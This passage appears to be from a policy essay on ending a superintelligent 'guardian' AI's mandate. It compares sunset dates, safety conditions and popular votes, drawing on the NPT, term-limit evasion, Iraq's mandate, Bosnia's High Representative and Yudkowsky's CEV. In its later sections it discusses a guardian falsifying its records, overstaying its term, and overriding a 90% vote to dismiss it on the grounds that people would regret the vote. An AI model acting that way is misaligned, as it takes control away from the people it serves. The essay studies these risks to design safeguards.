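Kysar and Gersen disagree about temporary laws in general, but they are closer on the kind of law a guardian's mandate most resembles. Gersen thinks temporary laws should be the norm for newly recognised risks, because legislators can revise them as they learn more. Kysar normally prefers laws without an end date, but less strongly for emergencies and experiments, and a guardian's mandate would probably be both an emergency measure and an experiment. Neither scholar was thinking about a superintelligence, though, and a mistake in its mandate may be harder to correct than a mistaken tax cut,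 which a legislature can reverse the following year.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest thing to a guardian with an expiry date may be the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It came into force in 1970, allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and committed the other parties to doing without them. Article X required the parties to hold a conference after 25 years and decide by majority vote whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or for one or more further fixed periods, but gave them no option to end it immediately.

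The conference took place in New York in 1995. A majority would have been enough, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, the parties wanted a consensus on so important a decision if they could get one. Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension had 111 sponsors. A group of 14 countries proposed successive 25-year periods. The conference's president announced that a majority plainly existed and no vote was needed. According to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), he asked for objections, heard none and declared the decision adopted.

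Malaysia's delegate then said that there was no consensus, and that a secret ballot would have had a different outcome. He thought that an indefinite extension left the nuclear powers free to do as they liked. They had promised to work towards disarmament, but by his count the two largest arsenals had grown from 38,700 warheads in 1970 to 40,000. He said that rolling 25-year periods could have kept the treaty going just as long, while giving the other countries a regular legal occasion to hold the nuclear powers to their promise.

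In return for replacing the treaty's fixed term with review without expiry, these countries got a stronger review process and a list of principles for disarmament. They lost the leverage that the end date had given them. China's delegate insisted that nobody should read the decision as a permanent right to nuclear weapons, but there was no longer an end date on which anyone could test that.

Most of the parties thought that the treaty made the world safer, and a lapse could have been disastrous, so the outcome does not show that they chose badly. But it exposes a gap in the renewal formula, which assumes that a renewal can only be for another term. Suppose that each vote on a guardian has an 85% chance of giving it one more term, a 10% chance of dismissing it and a 5% chance of making it permanent. The guardian then has a one in three chance of eventually becoming permanent. To avoid this,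 the mandate would have to rule out indefinite extensions from the start and make dismissal an option at every vote.

### Presidents who stayed

Presidential term limits are a harder test of end dates than laws or treaties, because the person who has to leave is usually the most powerful in the country. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at 234 presidential terms that expired in 106 countries from 2000 onwards and found 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which succeeded. They estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, and that outside the strongest democracies about half did.

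None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. They used other methods, which the study sorts by the main strategy in each case:

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

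All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, whereas 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a president who is strong enough to abolish the limit does so, while a weaker one tries for one more term. In Rwanda, which had about six million voters, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9% of referendum votes were in favour. Kagame said that he could only accept, and added that the country did not need an eternal leader.

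Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court in the study to block a president's attempt to stay past a term limit, when it stopped Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term in 2010. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts. Most of the other attempts failed because large numbers of people resisted, and in Burkina Faso and Paraguay protesters set fire to the legislature.

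More recent reports suggest that the problem persists. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) counted 14 African countries whose leaders had evaded limits to stay beyond two terms, and noted that compliance had been improving until 2015. Age limits can fail too. In October 2025, legislators in Djibouti removed the maximum age for presidential candidates so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term (Freedom House, 2026).

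These figures shouldn't be read as odds for a guardian, because presidents like power and, as Goertzel would object, an AI need not. But even if the guardian had no ambition, the people who benefited from its rule could use presidents' methods on its behalf. They could adopt a new mandate and claim that it restarts the count, or replace the guardian with a near-identical AI. Drafters could block both moves by counting the years from the day the first guardian took power and applying the limit to every successor with similar powers.

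Dixon and Landau (2020) suggest a different remedy in *Constitutional End Games*. They argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave only for a while, because they can hope to come back. In the meantime, other political forces have a chance to grow. A guardian's mandate could require it to step aside for five years after every 20 in power, and let people vote on whether they wanted it back. People would find out how well they could manage alone, which they couldn't learn from a vote held during its rule. But everyone would know in advance when the world would be unprotected.

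### Waiting for the date

A government that wants to turn an engineered virus into a weapon will almost certainly fail while the guardian is watching every laboratory. But if the mandate ends on 1 January 2100, the government can spend the years before then on work the guardian allows, such as training virologists and building vaccine factories, and start on the weapon on 2 January with most of what it needs. Its neighbours can work this out too. Even those that would prefer a world without such weapons might prepare to build them, for fear of being the only country without one.

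The guardian's threats would also weaken as the date approached. If it imposed 20 years of trade restrictions on a country in 2098, they would last only two years unless whoever came next chose to keep them. A government planning to break the rules would do best to break them near the end.

Renewable terms reduce the problem, since rivals cannot be sure that the guardian will leave. If renewal is 90% likely, a government that prepares for the end of a 20-year term will probably waste its effort. But that government would have a strong reason to campaign against renewal, which could make the guardian's departure more likely.

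The guardian's makers might keep the date secret by telling only the guardian and publishing an encrypted copy that people could check later. Rivals would not know when to be ready, but the public would not know the date either, so people could not tell if the guardian stayed in power past it, and could not object. Anyone who did know the date could sell it for a high price. Goertzel predicted that if people suspected the Nanny's developers of having a secret password, someone would probably capture and torture them to get it. The same could happen to people who were thought to know the date. A public outer limit, such as "no later than 2200", would prevent the guardian from overstaying indefinitely, but rivals could wait for that date instead.

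A random date doesn't have to be kept secret, because nobody knows it in advance. Every New Year's Day, a public lottery could have a 1 in 200 chance of ending the mandate. The guardian would stay for about 200 years on average, and rivals would gain nothing by waiting, because even after a century the average remaining wait would still be 200 years. However, there would be a nearly 10% chance that the mandate ended within the first 20 years, possibly in the middle of a crisis, and a 13% chance that it lasted more than 400 years.

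Unpredictability would also hurt the people who have to take over. Kysar criticises temporary laws because they make it hard for governments and businesses to plan, and Frazier warns that an unclear sunset clause leaves companies unsure how far to adapt to a law that may soon disappear. Those laws at least have a date on which somebody will decide whether to renew them. Under a lottery, a health agency would have to be ready every year to replace the guardian, and few governments would fund that for two centuries.

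The lottery could include a notice period, with the guardian staying for another ten years after the draw. Both the health agency and the government that wanted the virus would then have ten years to hire staff and build laboratories.

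## Ending when the danger has passed

A safety condition ends the mandate when the danger has passed, so drafters do not have to guess a date. For the condition to work, they must specify what has to be true, how to measure it, who will certify the result, and which side bears the burden of proof.

### Writing the condition

The mandate in the earlier example ends once every country can contain a new pathogen by itself. Nobody could apply that wording, because "contain" might mean stopping an outbreak within one city or keeping deaths below a million. The drafters need a condition that an inspector can observe. For example, the certifying panel could release a harmless tagged microbe in a random city in each country every year, without warning. A country would pass if its health service found the microbe within ten days and traced 90% of the people carrying it. The mandate would end when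 every country passed in the same year.

This version is much clearer, but a health service could get very good at finding tagged microbes and still be helpless against a disease that spreads twice as fast. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. An accurate condition tracks the real level of risk, even when people are trying to game it. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the world has met it. Finke also wants a condition to respect the sovereignty of the countries involved and to have worked before in other agreements. He rates several ways of ending or relaxing an agreement to restrict AI:

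| Condition for relaxing the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Preparedness" covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He ranks sovereignty second partly because a country that feels trapped by an agreement may break it. Nobody could break away from a guardian, so the drafters of its mandate might rank verifiability higher. People would need to know when the guardian was overstaying, even if they could do little about it.

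He rates the verifiability of preparedness as "medium," which may be generous, since he also calls how to determine preparedness an open problem. One of his examples is a test of an AI system's safeguards against misuse. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make the system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a panel that had certified the system after the first round would have been wrong.

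The exact wording of the condition also matters. Suppose there are 200 countries, each so well prepared that it has a 99% chance of passing the microbe test in any year. If their results are independent, the chance that all 200 pass in the same year is only 13%. Requiring every country to pass would therefore keep the guardian in power for years after the world was ready, and would let a single government keep it there forever by failing on purpose. If the mandate required only 190 countries to pass, a world this well prepared would almost always succeed at the first attempt, but up to ten countries might be defenceless.

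A separate problem is how much to ask of the certifier. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. The council could take everything into account, but governments might not accept its answer, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts or care more about other dangers, such as mass unemployment. Governments could instead give the council a list of specific technical problems and ask only whether anyone has solved them. This would rely less on the experts' judgement, but whoever writes the list would have to foresee which problems matter.

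The burden of proof works like the default in a renewal vote, because the side that has to prove its case loses when the evidence is unclear. How sure people should be that the danger has passed before they end the mandate depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ending it too early is 99 times as bad as keeping the guardian a year longer than necessary, they should be at least 99% sure. If it is only four times as bad, 80% is enough. People who suffer under the guardian will probably prefer the lower figure. Drafters could also shift the burden over time, so that the guardian's opponents bear it for the first 50 years and its supporters bear it after that.

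### Two texts on halting superintelligence

Nobody has written a safety condition for a real guardian, but people have written about when to lift a ban on superintelligence. The best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban to stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public buy-in.

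The words "not lifted before" make these two conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Governments could meet both and still keep the ban for another century without violating the statement, so it doesn't guarantee that the ban will end. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement calls for a ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023.

The statement also leaves open who counts as a scientist, how many of them must agree to make a consensus, and who announces that one exists. These gaps are reasonable in a sentence meant for thousands of signatures, but anyone turning it into law would have to fill them. They would also have to deal with the fact that scientists would need to agree a machine would be safe before anyone had been allowed to build it. The requirement for public buy-in is closer to a popular decision than to a safety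 condition.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much more detailed ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's main purpose is to reduce that risk in a stable and verifiable way. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids the largest AI training runs, monitors AI chips and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

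Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date, but a country may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must first surrender its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them, and the remaining members may still act against it if it then tries to build superintelligence.

Under Article XIV, all the parties meet for a review every three years. But only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and its vote must be unanimous. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force indefinitely, even if every other country believed the danger had passed.

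The conditions for lifting the ban are in the paper's main text and not in the articles. Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest four conditions that leaders might adopt:

- AI alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, have a years-long record of solving problems.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
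- Strong controls prevent people from misusing and spreading AI.
- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and other problems first. They leave the exact details open to debate and do not name a certifier.

MIRI's researchers were more precise about ending a smaller power. Article XII allows a country to sabotage, seize or even bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. The country has to publish the conditions under which it will stop. It must then stop without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, if the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment, or if the attacking country itself decides the threat is over. Any one of these is enough, whereas leaders who adopted all four conditions for lifting the ban would have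 to meet every one. It makes sense to be stricter about the ban, since the researchers think lifting it too early could kill everyone.

The details can reasonably be left until later, because people who have spent 20 years studying AI safety under a ban should know better than anyone in 2025 what conditions to set for relaxing it. Finke's recommendation follows this reasoning. He would set up a new organisation at the start to propose conditions, and the parties would have five years to agree on them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.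 Finke would instead impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

Postponement is riskier with a guardian because people would be negotiating its departure when it already had power over them. If the mandate ended unless they agreed by a deadline, anyone who wanted the guardian gone would only have to keep disagreeing.

Existing treaties offer drafters little help. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly rely on time limits and rights of withdrawal. A note in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, an earlier draft of MIRI's article, describes how treaties of unlimited duration end in practice. Some are replaced by a new treaty, and others collapse, like the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the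 United States left in 2019 and Russia stopped observing in 2025. The ban on superintelligence could also collapse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

### The evidence that a guardian removes

Suppose 20 years pass without an engineered pandemic. People might conclude that the danger has gone, or that the guardian is good at its job. We would expect the same quiet years in either case, so they are very little evidence for one explanation over the other.

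The better a guardian is at preventing pandemics, the less people can learn from a period without one about whether the danger has passed. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger persists. If it does, the guardian has a 99% chance of preventing any pandemic for 20 years. If the danger has gone, there will certainly be no pandemic. By Bayes' theorem, 20 years without a pandemic should lower their estimate only from 50% to 49.7%. If there were no guardian, and a persisting danger had a 10% chance of causing no pandemic in that time, the same 20 years should lower the estimate to about 9%.

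Finke makes a similar point about AI. A database he cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025. A rise in incidents would be a good reason to keep restrictions, but he thinks a fall would be only weak evidence for relaxing them, because it is far from clear that development would stay safe without them.

Foiled attempts are stronger evidence about the danger than an absence of attempts. If the guardian stopped 40 people from building weapons last year, the danger is still there. But if it stopped nobody, that might only be because everyone knew they would be caught. The guardian would also keep the records, and it might falsify them.

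People could learn more by doing without the guardian for a while. Finke imagines relaxing an AI agreement by gradually raising the limit on the computing power that developers may use, and a guardian could give up its powers in stages too. As a trial, it might stop inspecting one type of laboratory for five years. This would work fairly well for detecting frequent problems, but people would learn much less about rare disasters. If an unguarded world has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, it has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. To be 95% confident that the annual risk is below 1%, people would need to go about 300 years without a guardian or a catastrophe. As with a fixed end date, anyone planning an attack could also wait until the trial was over.

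So a condition based on what has not happened is a poor one. The microbe test is better because it measures what a health service can do, which people can observe while the guardian is still there. Its weakness is that people may later lose that ability.

### Losing the skills the condition demands

Dependence on the guardian does extra harm under a safety condition, because people lose the skills they need to meet the condition. If health services have hardly any outbreaks to practise on, fewer countries will pass the microbe test each year.

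Adults under legal guardianship face a small-scale version of this. When a court finds that someone cannot manage their own affairs, it can appoint a guardian to make decisions about their money, home or medical care. If the person recovers or learns to manage with help, they can ask the court to restore their rights. They generally need to show that they can make decisions, but they may have spent years without making any. For example, someone who hasn't been allowed a bank account would struggle to show that they can spend sensibly.

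The United States has no sound national figure for how often people under guardianship get their rights back. State courts keep their records in different ways, and even the common estimate that 1.3 million American adults have guardians is rough. Lawyers who work in the field generally regard restoration as rare. Even a reliable low figure would be hard to interpret, because many people under guardianship have dementia and will not recover, and the figure would not show how many of the others could manage on their own.

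The evidence problem comes up here too. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship, California's term for the guardianship of an adult, from 2008 to 2021. During those years she released albums and performed regularly in Las Vegas. Some people took this as evidence that she did not need a conservator, while others could say it showed that the conservatorship was working.

American states also differ on the burden of proof. Some require a person under guardianship to prove that they have regained their abilities. Under a model law that legal experts drafted for the states in 2017, the person only has to produce enough evidence to make a plausible case, and the guardianship then ends unless someone proves that there are still grounds for it.

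A guardian's mandate could copy that rule and also require the guardian to keep people in practice. For example, the guardian could leave one outbreak in ten to human health services and step in only if they were losing control. Some people would fall ill who would otherwise have stayed well, and it would be hard to explain to their families that the guardian had held back to give others practice. But if nobody accepts such harm, the condition may never be met.

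### When reviews go wrong

Even a well-designed test is sometimes wrong. Suppose the danger lasts for 20 years, and a panel reviews it every year with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the world safe. The chance that the panel makes no such mistake in 20 reviews is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the mandate has about a 64% chance of ending too early. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 18%.

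This happens because a panel that wrongly keeps the guardian can correct itself the following year, but one that wrongly dismisses it may never hold another review. Every extra review is therefore another chance to make the mistake that can't be undone. A panel with a 5% error rate that met only every five years would have a 19% chance of ending the mandate too early within 20 years, about the same as the 1% panel that met annually.

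A stricter test can delay the end of the mandate. Suppose a panel using a lenient test recognises a safe world in 80% of its reviews, and a panel using a strict test does so in only 20%. Once the danger has passed, the lenient panel will take 1.25 reviews on average to end the mandate, while the strict panel will take five. There is an 11% chance that the strict panel will still have the guardian in power after ten reviews.

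Ending the mandate only after the lenient test has declared the world safe in two consecutive years may work better than either test alone. The chance of a premature ending within 20 years falls from 64% under the lenient test to about 4%. In a safe world, the mandate ends after 2.8 reviews on average, which is still fewer than under the strict test.

That result depends on each year's mistakes being independent, and they may not be. If the panel wrongly passes the world because some laboratories happened to be closed during its visit, next year's visit will probably correct the error. If the test overlooks a whole class of pathogens, the panel will make the same mistake next year, so a second pass adds nothing. Two panels with different members, methods and sources of information would help more, although both might still rely on the guardian for their data.

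### Iraq's release from the British mandate

The League of Nations used the word "mandate" for territories that it placed under the supervision of a more powerful country after the First World War. Britain held the mandate for Iraq, a former Ottoman territory. The League's Covenant provided for advice and assistance to such territories "until such time as they are able to stand alone", but it did not explain how to measure that readiness.

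By the late 1920s, Britain had good reasons to judge Iraq ready for independence. Iraqis had revolted against British rule in 1920, nationalists continued to oppose it, and governing the country was expensive. In 1929 Britain announced that it would support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932, which would end the mandate. A 1930 treaty between the two governments let Britain keep air bases in Iraq and move troops through the country for 25 years after independence. British interests also had a large share in Iraq's oil. Britain could therefore give up its responsibilities while keeping much of what it valued.

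The League worked out what a territory should have to show only after Britain had announced its plan. In September 1931 the League's Council approved five conditions. The territory needed:

1. a settled government and an administration that could run essential services;
2. the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
3. the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
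4. enough money for the normal needs of government;
5. laws and courts that gave equal justice to all.

A newly independent state also had to give guarantees to the League, including protection for racial, linguistic and religious minorities.

These were sensible things to ask for, but the League had no independent way to check them. Its Permanent Mandates Commission, the expert body that supervised the mandates, relied on written petitions and reports from the country in charge, and did not inspect the territories. Kurds and Assyrians, two of Iraq's minorities, petitioned against being left without protection. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British High Commissioner in Iraq, assured the Commission that Iraq was ready, and said Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of this confidence. The Commission had doubts but accepted his assurance, noting that it could not have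 contemplated ending the mandate without it.

In the spring of 1932, Iraqi troops were fighting a Kurdish revolt in the Barzan area and needed help from the Royal Air Force. This should have raised doubts about the third condition, that Iraq could keep the peace alone, since its guardian was still helping. Iraq gave its guarantees on minorities that May, and the League admitted it on 3 October.

Ten months later, Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian civilians. The Assyrians were Christians, many of them refugees from Turkey, and other Iraqis resented them because some had served in forces under British command. In the summer of 1933, several hundred armed Assyrian men crossed into Syria, and fighting broke out with the Iraqi army when they returned. The army then killed unarmed Assyrians who had taken no part in the fighting, including hundreds in the village of Simele. Looters attacked dozens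 of other villages. Estimates of the dead range from about 600 to more than 3,000. The general in charge, Bakr Sidqi, became a national hero and led a military coup three years later.

The League didn't restore the mandate and mostly tried to find somewhere else for the Assyrians to live. Humphrys had accepted moral responsibility, but this carried no penalty, so Britain had risked very little by giving a mistaken certificate.

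By the League's own conditions, the mandate ended too early, because the new state did not protect its minorities, including the Assyrians. But another ten years of British rule might have made things worse. British forces had bombed villages to keep order during the mandate, and Britain's use of Assyrian soldiers had contributed to the hostility against Assyrians. Many Iraqis also thought, reasonably, that Britain had not really left, since it kept its bases. In 1941, after a coup brought an unfriendly government to power, British troops occupied the country again.

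### Bosnia's "5+2" conditions

Bosnia and Herzegovina has the opposite problem. The Dayton Peace Agreement of 1995 ended a war that had killed more than 100,000 people, and it created the Office of the High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. Two years later, the governments supervising the agreement decided that the High Representative could use much stronger powers. According to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026), these "Bonn powers" include imposing laws and removing public officials. The High Representative is a foreign diplomat whom Bosnians do not elect or dismiss.

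The supervising governments, known as the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, first tried to close the office on a date. In 2006 they planned to do so in June 2007, and in early 2007 they postponed it by a year. In February 2008 they gave up on dates and adopted five objectives and two conditions, which soon became known as "5+2". The objectives were:

1. to settle how the central state and other levels of government should divide state property;
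2. to settle the ownership of military property;
3. to carry out in full the arbitration award for Brčko, a disputed district in the north;
4. to make public finances sustainable;
5. to entrench the rule of law.

The first condition was that Bosnia sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the European Union, an early step towards membership. The second was that the Steering Board judge the situation there satisfactory, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement.

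Bosnia signed the EU agreement that June. It also moved quickly on the rule of law, because the Steering Board had defined that objective mainly by a list of documents, such as national strategies on war crimes and on reforming the justice system, which the authorities had adopted by the end of 2008. Their adoption was easy to verify, but it was a poor measure of whether the rule of law had been established. In August 2025, according to the Associated Press' *International envoy for Bosnia who clashed with Serb leader to step down* (2026), the authorities removed Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run half of the country, for disobeying the High Representative's decisions. Dodik had pushed for Republika Srpska to secede.

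State property has been much harder, because politicians have to agree on who owns forests, land and buildings, not just pass a strategy. Their disagreement over ownership reflects a deeper dispute over how much of a state Bosnia should be. In May 2026 the outgoing High Representative, Christian Schmidt, still listed state property among his priorities for the year (Aydogan, 2026, *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation*).

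The objective also gives a veto to people with a stake in the outcome. Primorski dnevnik's *Schmidt odhaja s položaja visokega predstavnika v BiH* reported that politicians in Republika Srpska have long wanted the office to close, while those in the Federation, the country's other half, warn that this could destabilise Bosnia. Anyone who wants the High Representative to stay can therefore help keep him there by refusing to compromise on property, and those who want him gone may not want it enough to give up their claims. Finke sees the same danger in AI agreements, where a condition that requires a particular country's participation would give that country considerable influence over whether the restrictions continue.

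Even a full settlement would not guarantee closure, because the Steering Board would still have to give a positive assessment. This requirement guards against closing the office when the country has met every objective on paper but is falling apart. It also means that nothing Bosnians do under the 5+2 conditions can oblige the office to close.

By 2026 the members of the Steering Board struggled to agree even on who should run the office. Schmidt announced his resignation in May, and a two-day meeting in early June failed to choose a successor. The United States backed an Italian candidate and European countries a French one, according to European Western Balkans' *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (2026). On 30 June the Board appointed Crishock, Schmidt's American deputy, as acting High Representative from 1 July, and gave itself until 14 July to find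 a permanent one. The analyst Adi Ćerimagić said in European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić* (2026) that, as of 10 July, it was still impossible to predict whether the Board would succeed.

The office had meanwhile become weaker without getting closer to its formal end. Ćerimagić explained that the acting High Representative could use executive powers only if someone endangered earlier decisions or the Dayton agreement, and only with the explicit political support of the supervising governments. These limits came from a diplomatic bargain, not from progress on the 5+2 list. But Katić's *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* reported that leading European powers wanted to preserve the office's full role, including the Bonn powers.

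Schmidt argued that the office was still essential because Bosnia had not carried out key reforms. Critics have long replied that the office is one reason for the delay, since politicians can leave painful decisions to a foreigner and then blame him for them. Bosnia has not gone back to war in more than 30 years, but the High Representative has been there the whole time, so the peace doesn't show whether the country still needs one. Ćerimagić thought that the uncertainty over the post in the summer of 2026 was having no real effect inside the country, where politicians were preparing for elections in October. This is weak evidence that Bosnia could manage without a High Representative, because the doubt about who held the job had lasted only a few weeks and all the earlier decisions were still in force.

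## Ending by popular decision

If people can vote to end the mandate, nobody has to guess a date in advance or measure how much danger remains. The people who live under the guardian decide whether they still want it. But if the vote is meant to determine whether the world is safe, a majority could end the mandate too early, for example a year before an engineered pandemic.

Someone might reply that people have a right to govern themselves even when it is dangerous, much as an adult may refuse medical treatment. On that view, the ending is premature only if the voters misunderstood the question or officials miscounted the votes. But an adult who refuses treatment mostly risks their own life, whereas a majority that dismisses the guardian also risks the lives of the minority and of children who could not vote.

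### Designing the vote

The drafters first have to decide who may call a vote. If the guardian can, it may choose a time when it is popular, such as the week after it has stopped an epidemic. A council could refuse to call a vote that it expected to lose. A petition is harder to block, but if it needed signatures from 5% of a world of eight billion people, the organisers would have to collect 400 million. The safest arrangement is probably to schedule votes in the mandate and let a petition bring one forward.

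Frequent votes let people act quickly when they change their minds, but like frequent safety reviews, they also create more chances for an irreversible mistake. If each vote has an independent one-in-six chance of falling during a bad mood and going against the guardian, ten annual votes have an 84% chance of ending the mandate. As with the safety panel, requiring two consecutive votes against the guardian would reduce that chance, in this case to 20%, unless bad moods tend to last more than a year.

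The wording of the question matters too. In January 1978 Chile's military ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, held a vote on his own government after the United Nations criticised its human rights record. The ballot asked people to agree that, in view of international aggression against Chile, they supported him in defending the country's dignity and confirmed that his government was legitimate. Someone who disliked both Pinochet and foreign interference had no good way to answer. A Chilean flag marked the "yes" option and a black rectangle marked the "no". Officially, 79% voted yes.

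A neutrally worded question can still group together voters who want different things. If 40% of people want to keep the guardian, 35% want human agencies to take over its work, and 25% want a newer AI to replace it, a yes-or-no vote on removing the guardian would pass with 60%, though the majority disagree about what should replace it. The guardian would stay if voters chose among all three options and the largest group won. The ballot could state exactly what will follow if the guardian loses, or a second vote could decide between the two alternatives, with the guardian staying in place until then.

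The drafters also have to decide whether a majority is measured as a share of the valid votes, of all votes including blank ones, or of everyone entitled to vote. They might require a majority in most countries as well, so that a few very populous ones could not decide for everybody.

### The weight of the default

The last choice is what happens if neither side reaches the required share of the vote. Suppose everyone votes, and 55% want to end the mandate:

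| Rule | Support needed to end the mandate | Result at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless two thirds vote to end | Two thirds | The guardian stays |
| Continue unless more than half vote to end | More than half | The guardian leaves |
| End unless at least half vote to continue | More than half | The guardian leaves |
| End unless two thirds vote to continue | More than one third | The guardian leaves |

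The guardian stays under the first rule even though most people want it gone, and it would leave under the last rule even if 60% wanted to keep it. The two middle rules are equivalent if everyone votes and the result is valid.

The second and third rules give different results when turnout is low. Suppose the rules count shares of all adults, 60% of adults vote, and 55% of those voters choose to end the mandate. Then 33% of all adults have voted to end it and 27% to continue it. Neither side has half, so the guardian stays under the second rule, which continues the mandate by default, and leaves under the third, which ends it by default. The same happens if a war prevents the vote. A default of continuing gives the guardian's supporters a reason to discourage voting or get the vote cancelled, and a default of ending gives its opponents the same reason.

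### Extrapolating what people would want

In all these designs, people might vote because of a mistaken belief. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they were better informed. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is to take box B. Similarly, voters might decide to end a guardian's mandate because they believe that every country can contain a new pathogen. If half the countries could not, and the voters would have kept the guardian had they known, their volition would be to keep it.

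Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to the whole of humanity. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances of extrapolation. A short one leads to a conclusion you would readily accept once someone explained it, a medium one to a conclusion you would accept only after a long education, and a long one to a conclusion your present self would find incomprehensible.

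The AI would then look for wishes that many people share, but it would not simply count heads. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. If most people were mildly annoyed by the guardian, for example, a minority who lived near dangerous laboratories and badly wanted it to stay might prevail. (Yudkowsky revised the essay within days of writing it, and came to doubt whether rules about the balance of wishes belonged in the AI's starting design.)

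He expected the calculation to be approximate, and imagined an AI that was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. That precision might be good enough for emergencies where nearly everyone would want the same thing, but it would be much less useful if humanity were almost evenly divided, with 51% wanting the guardian gone.

### The escape hatch and direct voting

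Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed moral principles for an AI never included an emergency exit in case the principles were wrong. CEV's basic goal provides one without a separate clause. If people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way.

An AI using coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could catch mistakes that an ordinary exit guarantee would miss. For example, if a ban on engineering viruses also blocked gene therapy, the AI would try to work out what the drafters and the patients would have wanted had they foreseen the problem. It could then immediately change the rule or end its own role.

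The escape hatch also has a default for when people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This is sensible for an AI that has not yet started work, since a failure leaves the world as it was. It is more dangerous for a guardian that has been holding back engineered pandemics for 50 years. People might disagree so deeply about the guardian's future that there was no coherent answer, and shutting down for that reason would be premature if the danger was still there.

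Yudkowsky imagined a world run by CEV as a temporary "breathing space" in which humanity could grow up. People's actual decisions would have some influence from the start, but the AI could override them if it predicted that people would be horrified by the results. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would get closer to their volitions, and control would gradually pass to their direct votes without a separate rule for the change.

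A vote to dismiss the AI would not necessarily be binding until the AI itself judged that people had become wise enough for their votes to count fully. Even if 90% of people voted for it to go, it could stay on the grounds that they would regret the decision. The League of Nations at least had an outside commission assess whether Iraq was ready for independence, though the commission did so poorly.

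### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky thought that before the AI started work, somebody might need to look at the future it predicted people would choose. This Last Judge would be an unusually tolerant and broad-minded person who could answer only yes or no. The programmers could also vote to stop the project. None of them would be allowed to adjust the outcome to suit themselves, because that would amount to taking over the world.

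The judge's task would be very hard. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Americans in 1800 to approve the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled by things their descendants value, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who vetoed everything shocking would block moral progress, while one who had learned to accept shocking things might approve a disaster.

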